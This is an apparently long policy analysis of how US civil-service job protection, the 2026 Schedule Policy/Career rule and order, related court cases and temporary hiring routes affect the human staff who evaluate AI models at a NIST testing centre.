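A zealot without expertise will miss their preferred result by 5 units on average. An expert zealot can correct for nearly everything and will miss by only 0.1, so expertise is worth 4.9 to the zealot in each period. Suppose also that half of all recruits are zealots and that, in the same units, learning costs 5.5 and the outside job pays 1 more. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

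| Situation | Benefit of becoming an expert | Cost | Does the zealot learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of keeping the job | 6.2 | 5.5 | Yes, and tries to stay |
| 20% chance of keeping the job | 5.2 | 5.5 | No |
| 90% chance, but the outside job pays 3 more | 4.9 | 5.5 | No, and leaves |
| 90% chance, but no discretion | 0 | 5.5 | No, and leaves |

Becoming an expert is worthwhile for the zealot only if the chance of keeping the job is at least 41 percent. The legislature also benefits from having an expert, even one with a different goal, because an expert zealot's results are on average 0.95 units from the legislature's target, compared with 5 units if nobody is an expert and policy stays at the default.

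That bias is a problem for the usual defence of the civil service. Several people who wrote in support of the 2024 rule praised the "neutral competence" of career staff, meaning their ability to serve either party equally well. In the model, neutral competence is impossible whenever officials and the legislature want different things, because only people with a stake in policy bother to become experts. The conflict disappears when both want the same thing, which is nearly the case for a measurement scientist who mainly wants the test result to be correct. But AI testing also attracts people with strong views about how dangerous AI is, and some NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano's appointment for a similar reason. A protected testing team would probably include both kinds of people.

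The model leaves out much, including bonuses for learning and any way for the legislature to punish an official for bad results. It also assumes that political leaders want good results. Moynihan points out that the arrangement fails when a politician values loyalty more than competence, because such a politician has no reason to offer job security.

### How well AI evaluators fit the model

AI evaluators' skills are in high demand. AI companies pay far more than the government does, and much of what an evaluator learns in government would be useful to them. Gailmard and Patty restrict their argument to expertise that loses at least some of its value when a person leaves. For general skills, the job market already provides the incentive to learn. If experience at a testing agency raises the salary someone could earn elsewhere by enough, even a slacker will work hard to become an expert and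 then leave, so job security would do little to encourage that kind of learning.

However, some of an evaluator's knowledge is specific to the agency, including classified information about threats, the history of the agency's own tests, and which officials need a result and how quickly. The argument for tenure still applies to this knowledge, and it is stronger for someone who maintains a classified testing programme for years than for an engineer who builds general evaluation software.

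The pay gap is a bigger problem. In the worked example, once the outside job pays about 1.85 more, the zealot will not learn even with a guaranteed job. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this kind of analysis to wages and promotion standards. They found that the personnel policies that work when expertise has little private value are quite different from those that work when companies will pay for it. Rules that suited postal clerks may therefore not suit an AI agency.

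AI knowledge also goes out of date quickly, perhaps within a year or two, and the 2007 model has no term for this. If the example is extended so that expertise loses half its value by the second period, the zealot's old knowledge is worth 2.45. A newcomer has an even chance of being a zealot with fresh expertise worth 4.9, so a newcomer is also worth 2.45 on average. The zealot then gains nothing for policy by staying and gives up the higher salary. Real employees can keep learning, and knowledge of how to design a sound experiment lasts longer than knowledge of a particular AI model. But an agency that gave its evaluators permanent jobs without the time and computing power to keep up would be protecting outdated expertise.

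Zealots may be unusually common among AI evaluators, since many people enter the field because they worry about the technology. Under the model's logic, this could make evaluators harder to retain, because someone who trusts the next recruit to care just as much has less reason to stay. Evaluators might also expect to do more good inside an AI company, a possibility the model does not include because only government officials make policy in it.

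The US centre's weakest point may be its lack of discretion, since it can publish little and nobody has to follow its advice. Its staff are close to the situation in the last row of the table, where a zealot gains nothing from expertise, however secure the job. If the model is right, stronger tenure would achieve little at the centre until someone used its findings.

### Objections and replies

Critics say job protection keeps poor performers in their posts. In federal staff surveys from 2021 to 2023, only about 40 percent of respondents agreed that their agency took steps to deal with a poor performer who could not or would not improve. In the 2024 rule, OPM replied that colleagues rarely know what a manager is doing about someone's performance, because managers keep such matters private. It also noted that managers can dismiss people for poor performance without first giving them a formal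 chance to improve. According to one nonprofit, agencies dismiss more than 10,000 people a year for conduct or performance.

That is less than half a percent of a workforce of 2.2 million, which shows that dismissal is possible but not that it is easy. OPM also cited a finding that 99 percent of permanent employees below the senior executive ranks were rated at least "fully successful" in 2013. Nearly everyone may have done good work, or managers may avoid giving low ratings. Critics pointed to five European studies in which job protection reduced productivity. OPM answered, correctly, that none of them examined the American civil service. Even so, one weak member would badly hurt a testing team of six, and its managers would need to decide who should stay during the first year, before full protection begins.

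A second complaint is that protected staff can resist elected leaders. Guo Xu, who co-wrote the Post Office study, told the American Economic Association that it "seems crazy" for a president to be unable to control workers through hiring and firing, but warned that politicians could abuse that power for private gain. OPM answered the complaint by saying that career staff have carried out the policies of both parties. Under George W. Bush, they helped build new personnel systems for the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and government lawyers defended those systems in court. Moynihan grants that civil servants are more liberal than the public, but finds that they broadly try to follow elected officials of either party.

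Biased evaluation is probably a greater risk in AI testing than open defiance. An evaluator who wanted stricter regulation could choose the most alarming test conditions, or give the worst result the most prominent place in a report, without disobeying any instruction. Ordinary misconduct rules would not catch this. Publishing the methods and letting outsiders repeat the tests would work better, and would also catch evaluators who understated risks to please their leaders.

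An advocacy group that opposed the 2024 rule argued that protection can deprive career experts of the influence they need, because political appointees who fear leaks stop consulting staff they cannot dismiss. Its example was Schedule F, which the White House developed in 2020 without involving OPM's career staff. OPM replied that dismissing people on suspicion of leaking would make everyone else afraid to speak frankly. Leaders could end up without honest advice with or without protection, and the better choice probably depends on how much a particular administration trusts its staff.

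Presidential control is also only one kind of accountability. Moynihan (2023), in *The risks of Schedule F for administrative capacity and government accountability*, describes an analysis of more than 24,000 requests from members of Congress to 13 agencies. Agencies with more political appointees were less responsive, especially to members outside the president's party. This matters for the US centre, whose halt in publishing drew objections from both parties.

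Some of the career system's faults have little to do with dismissal. Moynihan, who defends the civil service, concedes that federal hiring can be painfully slow, that veterans' preference makes it harder for talented non-veterans to compete, and that screening often rewards applicants for simply declaring themselves excellent. He favours having specialists in the field review applications and ask candidates to demonstrate their skills. An AI agency could do this and still offer permanent, protected jobs.

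The strongest objection to protection for AI testing staff is that it does not stop anyone from resigning. At least one of the US centre's three recent directors resigned, and agencies told OPM that they were losing technical staff, most of whom already had full protection. Defenders can fairly reply that insecurity would make the losses worse, since Moynihan cites evidence that employees who see their workplace becoming politicised are more likely to consider leaving. But to keep an evaluator who has an offer from a frontier company, an agency would probably also need to pay more or give the evaluator's findings more influence.

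## The case for staff whom elected leaders can remove, and the Schedule F dispute

American voters who dislike what the executive branch does can vote against the president but not against a career official. If the president cannot remove a career official who shapes policy, voters have no way to hold anyone responsible for the result. This is the main argument for making staff in policy posts removable at will, and it applies even to officials who are very good at their jobs.

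OPM makes the case for removable staff in the 2026 rule that put Schedule Policy/Career into effect. The Constitution requires the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but federal law is now so extensive that presidents have to delegate this work to thousands of career staff, under hundreds of thousands of separate provisions. No president or cabinet secretary can check all their decisions. OPM therefore wants these staff to have strong incentives, including the possibility of dismissal, to follow the president's priorities. It quotes James Madison's hope for a "chain of dependence" in which every officer depends on the president, and the president on the community.

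AI testing involves political choices that better measurement cannot settle, such as which dangers to test for, how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and whether to emphasize a model's worst result or its typical one. If the same protected staff made these choices for twenty years, they would be making policy that voters could change only through Congress.

Accountability is a good reason for elected leaders to control what the US centre tests and what the government does with the results, but a poor reason for them to control the results themselves, because the accuracy of a test score does not depend on who won an election. Voters also need to know what the government knew, and a president who can dismiss an evaluator over an awkward result can hide evidence about the president's own AI policy.

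### How hard it is to dismiss a poor performer

OPM's other main argument is the practical one that agencies find it hard to remove employees for misconduct or poor performance. It cites research by the Merit Systems Protection Board in which only 41 percent of supervisors were confident they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26 percent for poor performance. The Department of Health and Human Services told OPM that it had dismissed 5, 4 and 7 tenured career employees for poor performance in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024, out of a workforce of 90,000. In a 2024 survey, 30 percent of the department's staff said poor performers in their unit typically stayed and kept underperforming.

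The department's figures leave out people who resigned before a manager could dismiss them, and people who lost their jobs for misconduct or during probation. Even so, a dismissal rate below one in 10,000 a year is hard to explain by good work alone. In its 2024 rule, OPM said that colleagues rarely know what a manager is doing about a poor performer. It now argues, reasonably, that colleagues may miss the intermediate steps but can see whether the person is still there.

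The survey evidence gives less support to Schedule Policy/Career as the remedy. As several commenters on the rule objected, the surveys covered the whole workforce, while the schedule covers a small group of mostly senior posts. OPM replied that the research "does not recommend against" the schedule, which is true but proves little. A group of former Environmental Protection Agency officials told OPM that misconduct cases, unlike performance cases, are quick and easy to prove. If they are right, Congress could simplify the procedure for poor performance without making anyone at-will. OPM answers that decades of milder reforms, such as better training for managers, have had little effect.

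Slow removal probably does more harm in a small AI testing team than in a large department. A manager who needs many months to remove an engineer with outdated skills may lose that time for testing models that companies will soon replace. But this is an argument for faster removal throughout the team, and most of its members do not make policy.

### What political appointees can offer

If senior officials should share the president's aims, the president could choose them through political appointments. The best argument for such appointees is that they bring access, energy and alignment with the programme voters chose.

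An appointee whom the president's advisers trust can get a meeting on the day a dangerous test result comes in. Such access would have been useful to the US centre in 2026, when it had little apparent influence on decisions about models it had tested. An appointee also has only a few years to get results, so has more reason to push a slow organisation. Companies and other departments can usually take an appointee's word as the administration's position, while a career manager may need to check first.

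The centre's history does not clearly show these advantages. Chris Fall had served in the first Trump administration, but he left the director's post after about three months. Because appointees normally leave when the president does, an agency that relied on them for technical knowledge would have to rebuild that knowledge after each change of administration. The case for appointees is therefore much stronger for a director and a few advisers than for the people who build the tests. Whether appointees run programmes better than career managers is a separate question, which researchers have studied directly.

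### The statutory phrase and Schedule G

The legal dispute is mainly about the meaning of "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating". Excepted-service posts that fit this description have lacked the ordinary protection against dismissal since 1978, but neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has defined the phrase precisely.

"Confidential" normally describes a close working relationship with a senior official, not just access to secrets, so a Top Secret clearance alone would not bring an evaluator's job within the phrase. The Trump administration reads the phrase more broadly than its predecessors did. According to the Congressional Research Service, its interpretation covers staff who view, circulate or otherwise work with "non-public policy proposals".

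Before 2020, presidents applied the exclusion only to political appointees, mostly in Schedule C, which covers confidential or policy-determining posts. Schedule G, added in 2025, covers policy-making or policy-advocating posts. It closed a gap, because a political adviser who argued for the administration's policies but neither determined them nor worked closely with a senior official did not fit neatly into Schedule C.

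The regulations in eCFR class Schedules C and G as noncareer, along with any post for which the White House personnel office clears candidates in advance. Schedule Policy/Career covers career posts that are confidential or involve determining, making or advocating policy, so one of its advisers could do the same work as a Schedule G adviser in the same office. Leaders could dismiss either at any time, but a new president would expect only the Schedule G adviser to leave.

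An administration could use Schedule G to place its own policy advisers in the US centre without changing any engineer's employment status. This would give it more control over the centre's priorities, and evaluators would keep their appeal rights. However, the advisers would work close to the centre's reports without having a lasting stake in the centre, so the safeguards would depend on who may edit a report before publication.

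### Five and a half years of orders and rules

Trump signed the order creating Schedule F in October 2020. It required agencies to look for career posts that influenced policy, such as jobs writing regulations or working in policy offices, and to ask OPM to move them into the new schedule. No agency had moved any by the time he left office. Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and the April 2024 rule was meant to make it harder to revive.

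On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump reinstated the order and renamed the schedule, partly to correct the common belief that the posts would become political appointments. He also suspended parts of the 2024 rule and gave the president the final decision on which posts to move, which the 2020 order had left to OPM. Under the new order, agencies send proposals to OPM, which makes recommendations to the president.

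This change gives the government a legal advantage. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts strike down agency actions that are arbitrary or poorly explained, but current case law suggests that the president is not an "agency" under that law. A dismissed employee could still challenge what an agency did to carry out the president's decision, but a court might have less room to question why the president put a particular job on the list.

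OPM published its final rule on 6 February 2026, effective 9 March. The rule removed the 2024 protections and excluded the affected posts from the separate procedure for poor performance. OPM had received about 40,500 comments, 94 percent of them opposed and 5 percent supportive. Those proportions reflect how strongly opponents organised and do not measure public opinion.

Trump reclassified the employees on 3 June with an order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), and a 229-page appendix of job titles and position numbers; the rule itself had not reclassified anyone. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reported that agencies had one week to tell the affected employees. By then the employees had already lost their protection, since Kupor (2026), in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule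 Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, a memo to agencies from OPM's director, gives 3 June as the effective date.

### Who is on the June 2026 list

The order covers about 8,000 employees, roughly one in every 250 civilian staff in the executive branch. The administration had originally estimated 50,000. Nick Bednar, a University of Minnesota law professor who opposes the schedule, found that the appendix lists more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies (*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Several people can hold the same position. About 97 percent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale.

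Agencies differed greatly in how many jobs they put forward. The Office of Management and Budget has 137 positions on the list and 518 employees, while the Department of Agriculture has 81 positions and more than 74,000 employees. Many of the titles belong to managers, lawyers, and staff who handle budgets, procurement, or personnel. Bednar argues that much of this work is internal administration and falls outside the policy roles that Congress meant to exempt. The administration could reply that whoever controls an agency's budget and hiring has a large say in its policy.

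The drop from 50,000 to 8,000 has two possible explanations. An official said the president wanted to focus on the most senior policymakers and that there were no plans at the time to add more job titles, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. Bednar thinks the administration chose posts that would be easy to defend in court, so that it could win a favourable ruling and then add others. Both could be true. The June order allows for more additions by telling agency heads to propose further posts that meet the description, including posts in Schedule A.

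The appendix lists four NIST position descriptions, which share three job titles: senior policy adviser, supervisory policy adviser and supervisory senior policy adviser. None of the Commerce Department's entries mentions the US centre, an AI evaluator or a testing team. The list does not give offices within NIST, so some of the four descriptions might belong to policy staff at the centre. But the order does not appear to cover the people who design and run tests.

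OPM told agencies in late June that an employee has moved into the schedule only if the job's title, agency and position number match the appendix. A manager at NIST therefore cannot decide informally that an evaluator is now at-will. NIST also cannot remove a listed post from the schedule; only the president can. If people with different duties share a position description, the agency should move those who do not do the listed policy work to another description.

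The list does include some people who might use the centre's findings. Several export policy analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles the Commerce Department's export controls, are now at-will employees. So are the chief data and AI officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and a special projects lead in the Pentagon's AI office. Protecting the testing team therefore does not protect the government advice based on its results, because a NIST evaluator with full appeal rights may report a dangerous result that then goes to an analyst who has none.

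If the administration extended the list to the centre with the same emphasis on seniority reflected in the 97 percent figure, it would probably reach the most experienced technical staff and team heads first. NIST has its own pay system, which uses bands instead of the usual grades (Department of Commerce, 2025), and the top band for scientists and engineers corresponds roughly to GS-15. Losing these senior staff would do the most damage, and they are the most likely to make the final decisions on a report.

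### What reclassified staff lose and keep

The table compares a protected career post with the same post after the president has moved it.

| | Protected career post | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Open competition or direct hire | Usually public notice, job-related assessment and choice on merit |
| Dismissal | Notice with reasons, and time to reply | A single termination letter, with no formal chance to reply |
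| Appeal | To the Merit Systems Protection Board | None to the Board |
| Complaint of retaliation for whistleblowing | An outside body, the Office of Special Counsel, can investigate | The employing agency handles it under its own policy |
| Trial period | Usually one or two years | None, because the post is at-will throughout |
| Leaving the category | Not applicable | Only the president can move the post out |

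The change to whistleblower complaints may matter most for AI testing. Federal law bans retaliation against employees who report wrongdoing, and the Office of Special Counsel investigates violations. But the law excludes posts that meet the statutory phrase, so reclassified employees lose this protection along with their right to appeal. The president's order instead requires agencies to ban retaliation in their internal policies. A guide by an employment law firm, *How to Determine If You Are Now In Schedule Policy/Career*, points out that the agency where the retaliation occurred also handles the resulting grievance.

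OPM told agencies in February that the rule "reinforces protections" for staff who report waste, fraud or abuse, but this seems doubtful because the affected employees have lost an outside investigator and gained a policy that their own agency enforces. An honest agency might handle complaints well, but whistleblower protection matters most when an agency is dishonest, for example if its leaders have ordered a team to remove a finding from a report.

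Selection changes less, because OPM told agencies that although they cannot use direct-hire authority for these posts, they can design a process that is almost as quick if they advertise the job and choose on merit. The successful candidate then gets a notice, using wording from OPM's *Templates*, that the job is at-will and carries no right to a Board appeal. Those terms would weaken the US centre's offer to anyone also considering an AI company.

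Staff who move keep their health insurance and retirement eligibility. Agencies should normally give them some notice of dismissal, except in cases of serious misconduct, and should contact OPM before dismissing anyone. OPM lists performance, conduct and "mission-based" reasons as grounds for dismissal. Its examples of mission-based reasons include losing a security clearance and refusing a transfer to another city, which could affect an AI evaluator who needs classified information or whose team relocates.

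The June order also requires agencies with staff in the schedule to set aside a separate bonus pool for them, and requires OPM to create a presidential award. Under the order, a reclassified employee does not qualify for severance pay if the agency's written reason for dismissal is poor performance or misconduct, but may qualify if the agency gives another reason. An agency can therefore save money by citing performance or misconduct, and the employee cannot ask the Board to check whether the reason is fair.

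### Three AI jobs under the phrase

An evaluation engineer writes software, runs tests and reports how often a model succeeds. The statutory phrase covers posts that determine, make or advocate policy, whereas the engineer supplies facts to the people who do those things. OPM's shorthand for the phrase, "policy-influencing", is broader. In ordinary English it would describe the engineer, because a high score on a hacking test might lead the government to restrict a model. If the centre had hired the engineer under Schedule A, the Commerce Department's personnel rules would also suggest that the post falls outside the statutory phrase, because the department describes Schedule A posts as neither confidential nor policy-determining.

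The engineer's job is still not entirely safe. The June list includes epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Bednar could not tell from their titles what policy work they did, if any. An engineer who comments on an unpublished draft of an AI order might also fall within the administration's broad reading of the phrase. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) asked OPM to exempt staff at statistical agencies because the public needs to trust their data. OPM generally dismissed the concern and pointed to existing performance standards, according to AERA's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions in Federal Government*. OPM would probably respond the same way to a request to exempt an AI testing team.

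**A team head who drafts guidelines** is the hardest of the three to classify. NIST's AI guidelines are generally voluntary, so the team head can argue that they are technical advice and don't determine policy. The government can answer that companies and other agencies often follow them, and that choosing what counts as an adequate safeguard is a policy decision. The 2020 order named regulation writers as likely candidates for Schedule F, and guideline writers do similar work. The president also instructed agencies to consider the supervisors of anyone in a policy-influencing post, so a team head could become at-will because of one subordinate's duties.

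The risk of reclassification would depend largely on how the centre had described each job. The Department of Defense's *Identification of Positions for Placement in Schedule Policy and Career* (2025) told managers to look for policy duties in a job's official description. A job whose description mentions "developing national AI policy" is therefore more likely to be reclassified than one whose description mentions "preparing technical guidance on test methods", even if both employees spend their days on the same document. The centre could reduce the risk by separating the two kinds of work, so that the people who certify test results do not also draft policy recommendations.

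**A director** who sets the centre's agenda, negotiates with companies and defends its work in public easily fits the phrase. The Pentagon's criteria include public advocacy, in the news media or elsewhere, for the policies of an agency or administration. But a director might not end up in Schedule Policy/Career. If the White House clears the candidate, the job is noncareer and belongs in Schedule C, Schedule G or the noncareer part of the Senior Executive Service. If the job is a career post in the Senior Executive Service, that service's rules apply. Collin Burns's removal within days of his selection shows that a director's position can be insecure in any category.

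The accountability argument for at-will employment seems reasonable for the director, provided that the director cannot change test results. It is weaker for the team head and very weak for the engineer.

### The loyalty-test objection

Critics fear that leaders will use the schedule to test employees' political loyalty. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, called the June order "a blatant attempt to corrupt the federal government" (McKenzie 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). The union said leaders could both pay bonuses to staff who advance the administration's aims and immediately dismiss anyone they consider insubordinate. Its president, Everett Kelley, said employees who once felt comfortable reporting waste and fraud would now be afraid to speak out.

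OPM replies that the rule "explicitly prohibits political patronage, loyalty tests, or political discrimination", and that agencies cannot use the schedule for mass layoffs. Under the president's order, these employees also need not "personally or politically support" him or his policies, but they must carry out those policies faithfully and to the best of their ability, and can be dismissed if they fail to.

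The distinction between supporting a policy and carrying it out is fair, and most civil servants already work by it. But it is hard to prove which one a manager had in mind when dismissing someone. An official who dismissed a team head over an unwelcome finding could say the team head had failed to implement the administration's policy of encouraging AI, and might even believe it. With no appeal to the Board, the team head would have to complain to the agency that had just dismissed them.

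Loyalty tests are prohibited, but no independent body enforces the prohibition in the usual way. A president can also change an executive order, including its promises to staff, without Congress. The government's strongest reply is probably that voters will hold leaders who misuse the power accountable at the next election. Elections are a real check on dismissals that become public, but a weak one on a technical dispute inside a small agency whose results are secret, or on staff who soften a report because they expect trouble.

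Bednar suggested watching first for a wave of immediate, unexplained removals. Their absence would be good news but not conclusive, because the threat of removal can change what staff write even if no one loses a job. A better test would compare the reports of reclassified staff before and after June 2026 with those of colleagues who kept their protection.

### What the courts have decided so far

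Several groups have sued over the schedule, including the National Treasury Employees Union, the American Federation of Government Employees, the Government Accountability Project and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. Most of the lawsuits were on hold until the president named the posts, and could resume after the June order. No court seems to have ruled on the schedule itself by early December 2026.

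The plaintiffs' most direct argument is that the statutory phrase does not cover career posts, or at least not so many of them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the requirement that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But the phrase is broad enough that a judge could accept the government's reading without deferring to it, especially for senior managers.

A second argument is that the president may exempt jobs from the competitive service only when this is "necessary" for "conditions of good administration". In *NTEU v. Horner*, an appeals court rejected an earlier reclassification because OPM had not justified it. The June order seems written to avoid this problem, since it states that moving the listed posts is "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration". The courts will have to decide whether the president's statement is enough or whether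 they can ask for evidence.

Bednar believes that employees who already had protection from dismissal have a constitutional property interest in it, which the government may not take away without notice and a hearing. An appeals court ruled in 1954 that agencies had to follow dismissal procedures before moving someone out of the competitive service, even if the person kept the job. OPM answers that in 1978 Congress repealed the wording the court relied on. Bednar hopes that lower courts will block the schedule but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to the challenge.

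That expectation rests partly on the Court's recent decisions about the president's power to remove officials. In late June 2026 it ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A 1914 law let presidents remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The administration had told Slaughter only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities. The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions.

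The ruling makes it harder to protect an AI agency by giving it an independent board. It does not directly remove an evaluation engineer's protection, because an engineer is an employee, while a commissioner is an officer who exercises government power. Even OPM draws this distinction in its rule, where it cites an earlier Supreme Court case to argue that Congress has little power to shield officers "(as opposed to employees)" from the president. A team head or director who made binding decisions might be closer to counting as an officer.

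The administration has also claimed a broader power, citing Article II of the Constitution directly to dismiss some career staff, including federal prosecutors and immigration judges. It did so without relying on Schedule Policy/Career or following the usual procedures. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected this approach, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Several immigration judges are contesting their dismissals, according to Wagner, including the one whose challenge another court let proceed in December.

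The most important of these cases is probably *Jackler v. Merit Systems Protection Board*, which also concerns immigration judges. In June the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed to hear it with all its judges, a step appeals courts reserve for their most important cases (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The court had not yet held the hearing by mid-September, according to *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason* (Candela, 2026), an article for Justice Connection, a group that has filed briefs on the employees' side.

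If the government wins on the narrow ground that immigration judges are officers because they decide cases, AI evaluators would probably keep their protection. A broader ruling that Article II lets the president dismiss any career employee would matter far more to the US centre than the June list does. The centre's engineers could lose their protection without anyone reclassifying their jobs, and Congress could not restore it with an ordinary law.

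## The case for time-limited and special hires

The dispute over job protection is about current government employees, but most of the AI specialists a testing agency would like to employ work for companies, universities or nonprofits. Few are likely to want a thirty-year federal career. Some people therefore argue that the agency should bring specialists in quickly, keep them for a few months or years, and replace them before their knowledge goes out of date. American law allows this in several ways, with different limits on who can come, what work they may do and how long they may stay.

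### Why hire people for short periods

LawAI's November 2025 report gives several reasons to rely on outside experts in a crisis, besides their more current knowledge. Keeping hundreds of specialists on the payroll at competitive salaries would be very expensive, and federal pay ceilings probably make it impossible. The next emergency might involve a stolen model, a biological weapon or a hidden flaw in software that runs a power grid, and each would require different experts. With enough preparation, the government could also bring in outsiders faster than it could hire permanent staff.

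The pay gap is another reason for short service, because far more people can afford one year on a government salary than twenty. A software engineer who leaves a $500,000-a-year job at an AI company for a federal salary just under $200,000 gives up about $300,000 a year, or about $6 million over twenty years.

The America First Policy Institute is more concerned with ordinary hiring than with emergencies. It complains that the competitive rules stall recruitment, and that job protection discourages managers from hiring because a bad hire is hard to undo. It notes that in 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. It suggests that OPM use Schedules A and B more widely to exempt AI posts, or whole agencies, from the competitive rules. It also admits that attracting good candidates is harder than selecting them, and wider exemptions would do little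 about that.

LawAI's argument is about emergencies that last days, weeks or perhaps a few months. LawAI considers permanent capacity an important but separate problem. Much of the US centre's work is routine, because companies keep releasing models and someone has to be ready to test each one. The argument about current knowledge also applies to this routine work, but the argument about cost is weaker there because the centre needs dozens of people rather than hundreds.

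### The DARPA model

Supporters of short terms often point to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. LawAI lists it among the few places in government with real AI expertise. DARPA has roughly 100 programme managers, who typically come from universities, companies or other parts of government and leave after three to five years. Each one designs a research programme, chooses outside teams to carry it out, and ends work that is failing. In 1998 Congress gave the agency authority to appoint experts outside the normal hiring rules, for terms of up to four years that can be extended by two.

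The fixed term gives a manager a reason to hurry. It also lets a successor with no attachment to an old project end it. Both would be useful in AI testing, where a team that spent a year building a test may be slow to abandon it, even after every new model passes.

But a DARPA programme can end when its manager leaves, whereas a testing agency has to compare this year's models with last year's. If each new group of evaluators redesigned the tests, nobody could tell how much more dangerous models had become. DARPA can also rotate its managers because other people stay, including permanent administrative staff and contractors who support one manager after another. An AI agency that adopted DARPA's short terms would need similar supporting staff.

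### The routes into government

The table compares the main routes. Most of the details on Schedule A, loans and consultants come from LawAI's review of federal hiring law.

| Route | Who is eligible | Time to hire | Pay | Permitted work | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Anyone qualified for a shortage post | Varies; skips rating and ranking | Normal scale for the post; up to $197,200 at the US centre in 2026 | Any duties of the post | Four years for a term post, no limit for a permanent one |
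| Schedule A | Depends on the authority; some cover only academics | Usually weeks or months | General federal scale | Broad, and may overlap with regular staff | From 30 days to no limit, depending on the authority |
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and similar bodies | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Negotiated with the home institution | Broad, but no formal supervision of federal staff | Two years, plus an extension of up to two |
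| Expert or consultant | Anyone with the right expertise, including company staff | Potentially quick | About $163,000 a year in 2025, or unpaid | Nothing that regular staff already do | No limit if the work is intermittent |
| Contractor | Companies, other organisations and individuals | Quick under an existing contract | Set by the contract | Set by the contract, but no core government decisions | Set by the contract |

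**Direct hire** became the standard way to recruit federal AI specialists during the Biden administration's hiring campaign of 2023 and 2024. An October 2023 executive order on AI called for a surge in AI hiring, and that December OPM authorised direct hire for technical AI roles through 2028, an authority that remained in place after Biden left office. By July 2024 the White House had reported more than 200 hires. The campaign brought people in quickly, but many were still in their first year and lacked job security when the dismissals of early 2025 began.

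**Schedule A** is a collection of separate authorities, and an agency's freedom depends on which one it uses. The authority for a "critical hiring need" seems best suited to an emergency, because it covers almost any kind of expert and lets them do the same work as regular staff, but it allows only short appointments. Other authorities allow longer appointments but restrict who can apply. The government has to pay the whole salary under all of them, which puts off candidates who would take a large pay cut.

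**An IPA assignment** can cost the government very little, since the home institution may agree to keep paying some or all of the person's salary. A charity can also fund the assignment by giving money to the institution. The person on loan may lead a project but cannot, for example, write a federal employee's annual performance rating. After four continuous years, they must return to the home institution for at least 12 months.

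The IPA excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. LawAI thought OpenAI's position was unclear because the company combines nonprofit and for-profit parts. The scheme can still bring in very relevant people, such as staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Participants must have worked for their employer for at least 90 days, so an engineer who leaves a company for a nonprofit cannot immediately go into government on loan.

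The home institution can also end the loan at any time, though OPM advises 30 days' notice where possible. LawAI worries that an institution would be most likely to recall an expert during a crisis, when it would need that person too. One expert told LawAI that even in ordinary times, academics can find it hard to get leave when they ask well in advance.

**Expert and consultant appointments** are open to people at AI companies, but pay was capped at about $163,000 in 2025, when the centre was advertising technical posts at up to $195,200. Appointees can waive federal pay and keep a company salary, though that raises questions about conflicts of interest. The ban on doing regular employees' work limits these appointments more than the pay cap does. An agency may not use a consultant to cover a staff shortage, even though a testing team needs that cover after a resignation.

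These appointments can also be informal. An inspector general who audited the Federal Trade Commission's use of unpaid experts found that the agency had no documented process for identifying and recruiting them. Informality saves time but makes it hard to show later why an agency chose one company's engineer over another's.

**Contractors** can start quickly if the agency already has a suitable contract in place, but setting up a large new contract takes a long time. LawAI suggests paying experts a retainer to be available at short notice. NIST says its research associates get their salary and benefits from a partner university or a contractor and are not federal employees. They work alongside NIST scientists and may later move into federal jobs.

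The Pentagon has two further hiring options that the Commerce Department lacks. One is an exchange programme that, unlike the IPA, temporarily brings in staff from private companies. The other lets it hire a limited number of highly qualified experts outside the normal rules and pay them more than similar federal posts allow. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend the exchange to AI roles across the government, and to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on terms like the Pentagon's. Twenty such hires could make a large difference to the US centre because its teams are small.

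### One vacancy, line by line

In February 2026 the US centre advertised for a specialist in offensive cyber operations to help test how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. The announcement shows how several of these rules combine in a single job.

According to a copy of NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026), the agency issued the notice under direct-hire authority, which it justified by a severe shortage of candidates. Everyone who met the minimum qualifications would go to the selecting official, and veterans would get no preference. Federal employees who had lost their jobs could still get priority if they scored at least 85 on a separate assessment. Applications were open from 3 to 17 February. Candidates could send a résumé of up to two pages and answer four optional questions, but had to certify that they had not used a language model to answer them.

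The centre required applicants to "possess a current TS/SCI clearance", a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence that can take more than a year to obtain. This avoided the wait but ruled out nearly everyone who had spent their whole career at an AI company. The successful candidate was more likely to come from the military, an intelligence agency or a defence contractor. That may be right for a job about hacking techniques, but it does little to bring in knowledge from frontier AI companies.

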